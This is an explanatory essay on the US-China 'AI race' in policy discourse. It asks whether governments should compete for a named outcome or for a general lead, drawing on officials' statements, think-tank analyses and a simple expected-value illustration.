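# Competing for a Stated Outcome or for Its Own Sake in AI Policy

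## How AI policy came to be described as a race

A government that competes for a stated outcome wants to bring about or prevent something it has described clearly enough for others to check whether it has happened. When a government pursues competition for its own sake, the goal is to be ahead of a rival, and the government does not say what the lead is meant to achieve. Suppose one café owner wants to take more money than the café across the street, while another wants to earn enough to pay off a loan by next summer. If the café across the street opens a terrace that raises takings along the whole street, but raises its own slightly more, the first owner falls behind while the second gets closer to paying off the loan. If that café closes for a month, the first owner moves ahead, but the second may be no closer to paying off the loan.

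American officials mostly talk about AI as a contest for a stated outcome, and they usually call it a "race". A race, such as the one to land people on the Moon, has a finish line, and arriving first determines who gains. A competition, such as the one among carmakers, is a continuing rivalry in which positions can change and no single moment decides the result. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about which of the two AI resembles.

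A lead is the gap, in time or performance, between one country's or company's AI and its rival's. It means little without a named measure, because "AI" covers several things. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Models are one layer of the AI stack, which also includes the chips and data centres they run on and the applications that use them. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, public bodies and armed forces. A country can lead in frontier models but lag in diffusion, or the reverse.

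Two more terms describe AI that may be coming. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any mental task people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the possible gap between superintelligence and people to the gap between people and frogs. Diplomats have lately used the word more loosely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the American and Chinese presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" where most people say "artificial intelligence".

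### From Beijing's plan to the DeepSeek shock

An early landmark is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) of China's State Council, the country's cabinet. It called AI "a new focus of international competition". By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some of its technologies were to lead the world, and the industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips, and it listed domestic problems, such as an ageing population, that AI might ease. It therefore combined goals about China's rank with measurable targets. At least one later account abroad, *The Ethics of AI Ethics*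 (2019), an evaluation of AI ethics guidelines, mentions only the rank, giving China's aim as being "world leader in AI" in 2030.

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. When the commissioners presented an interim report in November 2019, they chose their words with some care. FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'* quotes the vice chairman, Robert Work, as saying at the launch, "We tried not to have a scorecard," though he also spoke of what would let America "win the competition". Schmidt did not name an overall leader. He said that China led in facial recognition surveillance and financial technology and might adopt some kinds of AI faster, while the West still led in inventing AI. Press coverage was less careful. Gizmodo, a technology news site,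 presented the same report as a warning about falling behind China and Russia in "the AI arms race".

The commission's own language hardened too. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), Schmidt and Work wrote that those who won the AI competition "will be positioned to win a much larger game", because every field of science and engineering would draw on AI. In the final report, the chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* advised the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also reports to Congress, gave the race a specific endpoint when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation as evidence of how far the race narrative had taken hold.

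The most vivid episode in the race narrative came in late January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed competitively with American ones on a small fraction of the computing power observers had assumed necessary. Investors sold shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers want, cutting its value by about $600 billion. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated DeepSeek for coming out of nowhere and putting China in front. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips built to a lower specification to satisfy American export controls, the legal limits on selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) finds that the two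 sides drew opposite lessons from this. American officials took R1 as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as a sign that they had failed.

Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that President Trump told House Republicans that American industries must be "laser-focused" on competing to win. In the same remarks, he called a faster and cheaper way of building AI "a positive", since American companies might copy it and save billions. DeepSeek's R1 model was good news if the aim is cheap and capable AI, even though it was bad news for staying ahead.

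Republicans and Democrats both use the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the effect of this language on regulation, quotes examples from a Senate hearing in May of that year. Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China".

### The goal of the American plan

In July 2025 the White House used the language of a race to frame a policy programme. The cover of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) bears the words "Winning the Race", and the introduction, signed by three people, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It adds that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". A shorter White House web page, titled *AI Action Plan*, repeats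 the statement but promises "economic and security benefits".

That passage names three outcomes: American influence over technical standards, economic gain and military gain. The plan's next pages add that AI is to produce new materials, medicines and ways to harness energy, create well-paid jobs and raise living standards for all Americans, and that allies are to build on American technology. Some of these outcomes can be checked, and the White House asked for some of the checks. It told the government's standards institute to lead efforts to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, and it told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American and foreign security services have adopted AI tools.

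The plan does not explain how the outcomes relate to the goal. It gives no measure of "dominance" and no date for achieving it. It also does not explain what makes an ecosystem the largest (its companies, its chips, its users abroad?) or why size alone should bring the benefits. The plan calls the competition a race, but it has no finish line, because Trump speaks in the statement printed at the front of the need to "achieve and maintain" dominance, which would require a country to keep competing after it takes the lead.

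The White House also did not rank its aims. It wants leading American open models, which it says "anyone in the world" may download and modify. It also wants to prevent adversaries "from free-riding on our innovation and investment", according to its summary page for *America's AI Action Plan*. An official deciding whether to encourage the release of a particular American model would find support for either decision in these aims.

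### "What one is racing toward"

People have doubted the AI race for as long as they have talked about it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, drawing on a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned in early 2019 about the race's side effects. It said that the race, whether "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", made technical precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely. Pascal and Hwang (2019) raised the more basic question of the race's goal that December in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, a commentary that the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, also carries on its site. They were responding to the NSCAI's interim report and to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who had said in a debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China".

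The arms race framework, they wrote, "raises the question of what one is racing toward". They reasoned that machine learning, the branch of AI then advancing fastest, is a toolbox. The same family of methods recognises objects in photographs and composes symphonies, so it was unclear to them what it would mean for a nation to win, or even to be "better". They still called American leadership "imperative" and thought military and intelligence uses worth the investment. "Leading, however, does not mean winning," they added. They considered superiority necessary but insufficient, because leadership also meant shaping rules for the use of AI, spreading its benefits widely and steadying relations between great powers so that rivalry did not end in catastrophe. Those are outcomes, though broad ones, and each requires some dealings with China.

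Pascal and Hwang's premise that AI would bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future is now dated. They wrote before general-purpose models could do such a wide range of mental work. Writers who expect AGI can reply that AI's separate tools are merging into one, so the race may have a finish line after all. It is still useful to ask what the race is toward, because someone who answers "AGI" has named an outcome that critics can examine.

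Nearly six years later, in the week of the American plan, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* made the same point with historical examples. Anyone could understand the goals of building an atomic bomb before Hitler and putting a man on the Moon, but nobody had offered "similar clarity" for AI. The industry's best attempt was AI smarter than people, with no agreed meaning of "smart". Axios noted that even the older contests ended untidily, including the space race, which the White House had invoked as a victory to repeat. Germany surrendered before the United States had revealed or used the bomb, and after the Moon landings both sides gave up sending people further into space for decades.

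Axios also called the AI race "more a convenient fiction" than a conflict whose outcome matters, a claim that went beyond its evidence. The lack of a scorecard shows that the competitors have not said what they are trying to win, but it does not show whether the stakes are large.

Several organisations publish indexes that rank countries by their readiness or capacity for AI, and some governments have made climbing the rankings a policy goal. A government can rise in some of these rankings without its citizens noticing any change. When Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined the indexes in 2023, it found one that gave the existence of a national AI strategy the same weight as the share of people online. Other indexes could count a large search service built on cutting-edge language processing and a city council's decades-old software as one AI service each.

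### The rivalry in December 2026

The answer to "who is ahead?" still depends on the measure. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an opinion piece from November 2026, gives the United States an undisputed lead of six to nine months in models and roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Wang gives China the advantage in building AI into the whole economy and in electricity, where it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. The trends also differ by measure. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes Chinese advances in models that have put American policy at a crossroads, while Wang sees the gap in computing capacity widening. Liu and Widder observe that each big Chinese release prompts the question "who is winning?" in Washington and Silicon Valley, as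 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did in July. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments planned to hold a first meeting by November. The official slogan has also become shorter. Trump's version, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not say what the winner would gain.

Some people who take the question of 2019 seriously want governments to name the outcome before they choose any measure, since a goal of "winning" gives them no way to decide what to fund or when to stop. Others defend trying to stay ahead in general. They argue, much as the NSCAI did when it referred to a "much larger game", that whoever leads in a technology with so many uses will benefit, even if nobody can yet list the benefits.

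Others accept that policy needs an outcome and propose a particular one. The review commission of 2024 proposed reaching AGI first. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing for AGI because a rival might get there first, the contest could set off a war, and people could lose control of what they had built. Advocates of diffusion care more about how widely a country uses AI than about who invents it, the distinction that Schmidt drew in 2019. The White House wrote in 2025 that the bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption". Defence and security specialists tend to seek narrower outcomes, such as an advantage in a given military task or protection against a given kind of cyberattack.

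Some doubt that the US and China are in a race at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one such sceptic, who says the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as fiction and is still mostly fiction, told almost entirely in the West and often by people who profit from it. On this view, the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

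## The argument for naming the outcome first

Someone can believe that the United States and China are in a real contest over AI and still ask what the American government hopes to get out of it. The case for answering that question before choosing any measures rests on four premises:

1. A government that has not stated an outcome cannot tell whether its policy has succeeded.
2. It cannot choose between measures that serve different ends.
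3. It cannot weigh what a measure costs.
4. It cannot know when to stop, or what to offer a rival.

If these points hold, "winning" is not yet a goal officials can work towards, even if the stakes are high. Much of the reasoning comes from a dispute among foreign policy writers about the word "competition".

### "A means to an end"

The first Trump administration built its 2017 national security strategy around competition with China and Russia. Its 2018 defence strategy ranked rivalry between states above terrorism as the country's main security concern. In October 2018, *Competition With China Isn’t a Strategy*, published in War on the Rocks, said that officials at every level described their China policy with one word, "competition". Ali Wyne (2019) wrote that "competition is a means, not an end", and compared a government that forgets this to a seesaw, which moves but goes nowhere.

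The fullest version came from the political scientist Daniel Nexon in early 2021, when President Biden had just taken office and might have kept the Trump framework. In *Against Great Power Competition*, an essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs, Nexon (2021) accepted that leading states always compete but argued that competition should not be the organising principle of foreign policy. Nexon wanted a country to compete over something specific, after asking whether competing would work better than cooperating, how much the thing at stake is worth, and how getting it would serve longer-term goals. For example, an official who thinks the United States must keep any single power from dominating Europe and Asia can ask whether rivalry with Russia over influence in Ukraine serves that goal, and how much of it is worthwhile. If the official's instructions are instead to struggle for supremacy everywhere,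 "the means collapse into ends", as Nexon put it, and there is no separate goal against which to judge the rivalry.

Jessica Chen Weiss, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to Beijing in *The China Trap* (2022), just after a year on the State Department's policy planning staff. Weiss wrote that Washington "has struggled to define success", or even to describe a lasting arrangement that both governments could accept with tolerable burdens. Weiss wanted officials to judge a sanction, a tariff or a military move by whether it brought the world closer to the one America wants, and not to count harm to Chinese interests as success in itself. Weiss also thought the alarm about Beijing was well founded and wanted to keep deterring Chinese aggression.

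### Testing the premises

Officials can measure who is ahead in AI without saying why they want to lead. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast interview, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, said that about 75% of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI was in the United States or run by American companies, against about 15% for China, and that Chinese models were perhaps six months behind. He also called competition "more verb than outcome" and said that Washington was united on competing but had no agreed end state. His figures show an American lead, but without a stated purpose nobody can say what that lead should have produced by now.

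Choosing what to measure is a further difficulty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* finds that Americans judge the contest by test scores for frontier models, the building of data centres and the expected date of AGI, and rarely by the categories that China emphasises. Each government could therefore correctly report that it was winning by its own measures. The first premise holds only in a narrower form, which is that a government without a stated outcome can measure its position but cannot tell whether that position benefits the country.

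An outcome can be something to pursue or maintain indefinitely. Governments pursue economic growth and publish figures on it every quarter, even though, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts it, "There is no GDP race". Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, describes a think-tank report that sorts views on China by whether they aim at an "end state" or a "steady state". Either kind satisfies the premise if people can check it. For example, keeping foreign hackers from being able to switch off the power grid is a steady state that requires continuing work.

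Nexon supports the second premise, that officials need an outcome to choose between measures, by pointing out that people have used great-power competition to "justify almost anything". In the 1990s, supporters of large military budgets said the money would keep rivals from emerging, and later that it was needed to compete with the rivals that had emerged. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* argues that American leaders like the word "competition" because they can use it to describe any hostile measure. In AI, the word "race" is just as broad. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Others give the same reason for strict export controls.

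The premise matters less when one policy serves many ends. Nexon wanted heavy investment in education and infrastructure. In a companion post, *An "Era of Great-Power Competition" is Not a Thing* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2021), he added that America should want this even if every other great power were friendly. Officials most need a stated outcome when ends conflict, as the White House's aims for open American models do.

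The third premise concerns cost, which is hard to judge without knowing what the money or sacrifice is for. Weiss cites a 2021 survey in which 43% of international graduate students and early-career scientists in American physics considered the country unwelcoming, and a study in which 67% of faculty of Chinese origin had thought about leaving. Weiss blames efforts to guard research against Chinese spying, together with attacks on Asian Americans. If guarding research is meant to keep American science strong, the policy is damaging what it should protect, but if it is meant to keep knowledge out of China, officials might accept the departures as a side effect. Duck of Minerva's *The Competition Metaphor in International Relations* applies the point to democracy, arguing that a country that confronts China to protect democracy defeats itself if it weakens democracy in the process.

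*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives an AI example. It quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered AI into a range of military systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the wider belief that a country will become secure by removing safety rules and dominating AI. Nobody can check Hegseth's comparison of risks without knowing what the speed is for. People who favour staying ahead in general dispute this premise more than the others, because they think a lead has value before anyone knows its uses.

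One half of the fourth premise concerns what to offer a rival. Weiss argues that threats deter only if the other side also receives assurances, so Washington should work out which Chinese initiatives it would accept and on what terms. A government that aims only to be ahead has little to offer, since almost anything that helps the rival narrows the lead.

The Manhattan Project suggests that a stated outcome can give competitors a point at which to stop without ensuring that they do. The project's stated outcome was to get the atomic bomb before Hitler. In an undated essay, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern argues that the project's leaders should have asked what the bomb was for once they could see that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The leaders continued the project anyway.

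Governments also have reasons to hide some of their intentions from rivals. The United States has long declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. Weiss wants clarity about ends, but criticised Biden for remarks that seemed to abandon this ambiguity. The premise therefore requires officials to know what outcome they want, but does not settle how much of it they should publish. Voters will find it harder to hold officials to that outcome if less of it is public.

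### What winning at AI would mean

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner, interim head of a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and a former OpenAI board member, was "perfectly happy" to call the United States and China competitors in AI. Toner would not call it a race, because a race requires a finish line. Some people in AI think the finish line is the first system able to improve itself, because its owner could then use each generation to build a better one and gain a permanent lead. Toner thought this possible but far from clear. AI might instead keep advancing and spreading through many uses, so that a slight lead at any moment would not decide the outcome. Toner warned that people who assume a winner-take-all race will think certain trade-offs are obviously right when they are not.

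*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward speed. Chess champions could play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and an onlooker could not infer from their effort what the prizes were for. Grace's title comes from a second example, in which several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because developers use the race to excuse harm to other people and to explain why they don't try to agree with rivals to slow down. Both excuses depend on speed being in the developers' interest, and the fact that they are racing doesn't show that it is.

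Even policymakers who spoke of a race found it hard to say what winning would involve. In October 2024 Chatham House and Aspen Digital brought together more than 50 American and British policy people to work out what competitiveness in an "AI race" with China meant. Two months later Reva Goujon, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, wrote in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that no government or company in the contest had a clear vision of winning or of the geopolitical return on its investments. High stakes make this lack of clarity more dangerous. In Goujon's account, the United States, China, middle powers and technology companies are fighting over whose idea of world order will prevail, and American attempts to hold China back could lead Beijing to seek leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

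Gwern challenges advocates of racing with a scenario in which America builds AGI a year or two before China, and China, now certain it can be done, starts a crash programme. Gwern asks, "Then what?" The United States could hack Chinese programmes to sabotage them, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China, or license its AGI to Beijing in exchange for peace. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth until China caught up. Gwern wants advocates to name their plan and explain why a real government would carry it out when easier stopgaps were available. Gwern does not accept asking the AGIs for a plan as an answer, because they might propose one that the government has already refused to consider.

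The challenge is hard to answer for anyone who expects a short lead. An advocate who expects the first AGI to confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals permanently, has a partial answer, but must then say openly that the United States would use that advantage.

Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) replaces the single race with five contests, each with its own problems and remedies.

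| Contest | What winning would mean | What Kahl and Mitre want the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Reaching AGI first | Secure computing power, data, talent and energy for developers; enforce export controls; guard laboratories against spies |
| National security | A decisive military and intelligence advantage, with people and machines working in teams | Test frontier models for military uses and for misuse; develop tools jointly with companies |
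| The economy | AI at work across industry, raising productivity without mass unemployment | Subsidise AI and robots in manufacturing, logistics and energy; retrain workers and strengthen unemployment benefits |
| The global AI stack | Most of the world relying on American technology and standards | Help finance digital infrastructure in developing countries and offer them American cloud computing |
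| The race to the bottom | Nobody can win; success is avoiding catastrophic misuse, accidental escalation and loss of control | Rehearse crises; share information about incidents and safety with China |

Kahl and Mitre call all five "races", though only innovation has anything like a finish line, and they doubt that finishing first would be decisive. The division still helps with the second premise. A subsidy for factory robots belongs to one contest and a loan for a data centre in Africa belongs to another, and an official can ask whether each one worked. The division also makes it possible to describe mixed results, which is hard to do when the only question is whether America won. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Kahl argues that a lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in others, and that the most likely result is an "asymmetric" balance in which each country leads in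 different parts of AI.

Most of the five, however, are areas of competition without a clearly defined result. A "decisive advantage" in intelligence means little more than being ahead. The only threshold comes from Sacks, whom Kahl and Mitre quote as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its AI stack. That is a market share, and it leaves open what Americans gain from it. In the interview with Chivvis, Kahl described the purpose of competing as securing American interests, security, prosperity and way of life, which are goals that every country has. He also gave a more specific example, that China has planted malware in American infrastructure, probably so that it could cut the power in a war. Preventing China from doing this is an outcome that engineers can test.

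### Three conclusions from the same premises

A government that accepts all four premises can still adopt quite different policies, including naming its outcome and then competing hard for it. Nexon criticized competition as a guiding idea but thought it justified in several areas, and would not have traded away Taiwan's autonomy for Chinese help on climate change.

A government can also compete in some contests and stay out of others, as Kahl and Mitre advise. To do so, it must judge case by case whether rivalry or cooperation works better, and watch how the contests affect one another. Moving quickly helps a country reach AGI first, but it also tempts both sides to cut corners on safety, as Kahl and Mitre acknowledge. A government therefore cannot pursue AGI as fast as possible and still stay out of the race to the bottom on safety.

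Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, would drop the idea of an AI race. They think an American lead is worth having but "not qualitatively different from a lead in any other globally competitive industry". Governments weigh the advantages of leading in medicines or cars against the harm those industries can do, and Arbel and Tokson want the same cost-benefit analysis for AI. They think talk of a race turns modest benefits into "categorical imperatives" and makes deregulation look compulsory when it is one option among several. They also name the outcome they want, which is for the United States to supply the most capable, safest and most reliable AI.

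Besides the four premises, Arbel and Tokson's conclusion depends on the benefits of a lead being modest. They support this by arguing that AI knowledge leaks and rivals soon catch up. They add that the only way to win a military AI race for good would be to conquer China, wreck its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and that a government with such a plan owes the public an honest debate about it. But an analyst who expected a decisive strategic advantage could use the same cost-benefit analysis and favour racing. Arbel and Tokson reply that superintelligence would also do enormous harm if its makers could not control it. The two sides then disagree about facts and probabilities, and cost-benefit analysis gives them a common way to set out that disagreement but does not settle it.

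Arbel and Tokson overstate one effect of the race metaphor. They write that safety cooperation, slower development and agreements on military AI are not "conceivable" if the only question is who finishes first. Kahl and Mitre use race language throughout and still recommend working with China on safety, and in 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel while the contest went on. Race language has not made such measures unthinkable, though it probably makes them harder to defend in Washington.

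### When the outcome is victory over Beijing

Naming an outcome can also make a rivalry more bitter. A good test of this is *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), by Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican former chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Like Nexon and Weiss, they complained that American policy lacked an end goal. They wrote that Biden's policy of "managing competition" risked "emphasizing processes over outcomes".

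Pottinger and Gallagher asked "What would winning look like?" and answered that China's leaders would give up trying to defeat America and its partners, whether by war or by cold war, and the Chinese people would find the inspiration to try ways of governing without repression. To reach that outcome, they proposed that Washington raise military spending from about 3% of national income to 4% or even 5%, with an extra $20 billion a year for five years to deter an attack on Taiwan. Washington would also end China's normal trading status, extend export bans from advanced chips to quantum computing and biotechnology, and try to break through China's internet censorship. They warned that these measures would cause more friction but thought the result worth it.

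*Keeping an Eye on the Long Game*, a blog post by CDR Salamander that strongly supports Pottinger and Gallagher, quotes the replies at length. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought the plan risked "runaway escalation" and would lose America the support of its allies. Weiss and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, compared it to the "rollback" policy of the 1950s, which they thought brought the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war. Pottinger and Gallagher answered that they were not proposing to start a cold war, because Xi was already waging one.

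Doshi's reply also contains evidence against the second premise. Doshi rejected Pottinger and Gallagher's goal but praised their Taiwan fund, and observed that most policymakers were arriving at similar measures wherever they started. People who disagree about the goal can evidently agree on near-term measures. They are likely to disagree later about how far to go and what to concede.

That later question exposed a gap in the stated victory. Doshi understood the plan as waiting for the Communist Party to collapse. Kahl read Pottinger's end state the same way and called such a policy "infeasible and probably reckless". In The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), Gallagher and Pottinger protested that they had "explicitly disavowed" regime change and had only expressed a hope about what Chinese citizens might one day choose. Well-informed readers thus could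 not agree on whether the outcome included the end of China's government. The answer determines what Washington could offer, because China's rulers might accept a bargain if they only had to abandon a struggle, but would have no reason to if they expected to be overthrown. Pottinger and Gallagher's statement gave Beijing cause for alarm without making clear what it could do to end the competition.

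Clearer wording would fix that gap without making the policy gentler. Gwern recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to drop nuclear bombs on Moscow immediately, and calls it a viable plan, at least in theory, for keeping America's nuclear supremacy, but says it was never going to happen. The plan had a purpose, a matching measure, and a point at which the attackers could stop. It should have been rejected because of the number of people it would kill, but the four premises contain no rule about how much that should count.

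Advocates of restraint can be as vague as their opponents. Weiss wants a "positive-sum vision of a reformed international system" that includes China. An official would find it about as hard to tell when that goal had been met as to tell when the Chinese people had found their inspiration.

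## The argument for staying ahead in general

Many American officials want the United States to lead in AI without tying the lead to any one result. J. Michael Waller, an analyst at the Center for Security Policy in Washington, holds an absolute version of this view, writing in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the country "can afford no peer competitor in AI" and "must always dominate". Elected officials in both parties are usually less absolute, but many share the basic view. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks were still worried in June 2026 that China was eroding the American lead.

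A country may have several reasons to seek a general lead in AI rather than a specific outcome. AI has many uses, and nobody knows which of its capabilities will matter most, so a lead lets the country choose later which to pursue. Having a rival also makes it easier to raise money and political support. A vague goal keeps supporters united and reveals little to the rival.

### A technology with many uses

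Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would have "countless revolutionary applications". He listed innovation, jobs, national security, health care, free expression "and beyond". He said the United States led in AI and the administration "plans to keep it that way", according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a transcript of the speech. Someone who expects countless applications has little reason to make any one of them the purpose of staying ahead.

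Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a May 2025 hearing by saying, "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st century global order" (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Democrat Chuck Schumer had already warned about losing that lead. On 27 January 2025, he said that unless Congress led the way "we are going to fall behind", according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere," he said the next day, listing the economy, the military, science and education (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). He did have a specific outcome in mind, as he called AGI "the ultimate goal" in the same speech, but he thought that losing the lead would do harm long before anyone reached it.

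Brandon Kirk Williams, then a senior fellow at a research centre in the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, makes the fullest scholarly case for staying ahead in general. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) expects a rivalry lasting decades, in which AI becomes as common as electricity. The stakes he lists include economic growth, a transformation of warfare, control over a country's own digital systems, protection against biological threats, and deterrence. His similarly broad advice is that the United States "must run faster" by building data centres, making AI hardware at home, encouraging open-source models and adopting AI quickly in government, while keeping advanced chips and American investment out of China's AI industry.

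The comparison with electricity helps explain why people who hold this view resist naming one outcome. A government that had backed electricity only for street lighting would have missed its uses in factories and refrigerators.

People have also been poor at predicting which part of a technology would matter. DeepSeek's money came from its chief executive's hedge fund, as Williams points out, not from the state funds China had set up to find such companies. Williams took its success as a sign that "strategic surprise could occur". R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, gives an American example in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). The United States rolled out 5G mobile networks on a large scale, but its security officials still despaired because the country relied on equipment made elsewhere. Officials who had aimed only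 at coverage would have met their target and still depended on foreign equipment.

Cruz's example is the internet, which Washington regulated lightly in the 1990s. He credits that choice with five years of record gains in productivity and investment. He also said that the American and European economies were almost equal in size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger. This is decent evidence for encouraging a technology before anyone knows its best uses, though Cruz attributes the growth to shale oil and gas as well as to technology. It is weaker evidence for staying ahead of a rival, because the gains he describes did not depend on how far behind a rival was.

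### Keeping options open

A government that doesn't know what it will want from AI may still value being able to choose later. Economists call this option value. Vance came close to this argument in The Glenn Beck Program's *JD Vance*, a May 2025 radio interview. He guessed that the United States was 12 months, maybe two years, ahead of China in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. If China caught up, he said, "We may never ever have an edge on China in this space again." He compared the danger to a battlefield where the Americans had muskets and the Chinese had M-16 rifles.

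If a country can give up a lead whenever it likes but can never regain one, it should keep the lead while it is unsure. The argument depends on a lost lead being impossible to regain, and the evidence for that is mixed. Chinese and American companies have both moved quickly to catch up when behind. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it worked. As Arbel and Tokson recount, DeepSeek mastered the approach within four months, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

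Arbel and Tokson also point out that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. Both technologies require huge investment and manufacturing know-how that people cannot learn from a published paper. Option value is therefore a better reason to protect a lead in chipmaking than a lead in models. AI that improves itself might make a lead in models permanent, but an official who relies on that possibility has a particular capability in mind.

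### An illustration with three prizes

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when a general effort makes sense. Suppose that AI offers three prizes, perhaps better medicines, control of chipmaking and secure computer networks, and that one of them will prove decisive. A government with a fixed budget can make a general effort, which raises its chance of winning each prize by 10 percentage points, or spend everything on one prize, which raises its chance of winning that prize by 24 points and leaves its chances of winning the other two unchanged.

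General effort is worth 10 points whichever prize proves decisive. Targeted effort is worth 24 points multiplied by the probability that the government has picked the right prize. Officials with no idea which to pick have a one-in-three chance of being right, so targeting is worth 8 points to them and they should spread the money. If they are 50% confident in their pick, targeting is worth 12 points and they should concentrate the money on it. The two approaches are worth the same when confidence is 10 divided by 24, or about 42%.

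The same arithmetic works if all three prizes matter somewhat. Officials then replace the probability with each prize's share of the total value, and targeting is better only if one prize accounts for more than about 42% of that total.

General effort has option value if the officials can learn along the way. Suppose results are proportional to spending, and the officials discover which prize is decisive after spending half the budget. If they spent that half on general effort, they have 5 points on every prize, and putting the other half into the decisive one adds 12, for a total of 17. If they had started with a random prize and switched once they knew the decisive one, their expected total would have been 16. If they had kept spreading the money after they knew, they would have had 10. Officials who don't know at the start which prize is decisive therefore do best to begin broadly and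 narrow down later.

This calculation needs a list of prizes and a measure of progress towards each one, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants only to be ahead. Without them, officials cannot say that general effort raised the chance of winning any particular prize by 10 points, and they cannot notice halfway through that one prize has become decisive. In the last version, noticing this raised the total from 10 points to 17. Liu and Widder complain that preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked, and failing to ask which prize is turning out to matter would be a serious omission.

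The example also assumes that general effort has no downside beyond using up the budget. If its side effects did 2 points of harm, its value would fall from 10 to 8, and the confidence needed to justify targeting would fall to one in three. Officials who picked a prize at random would then do as well as those who chose general effort.

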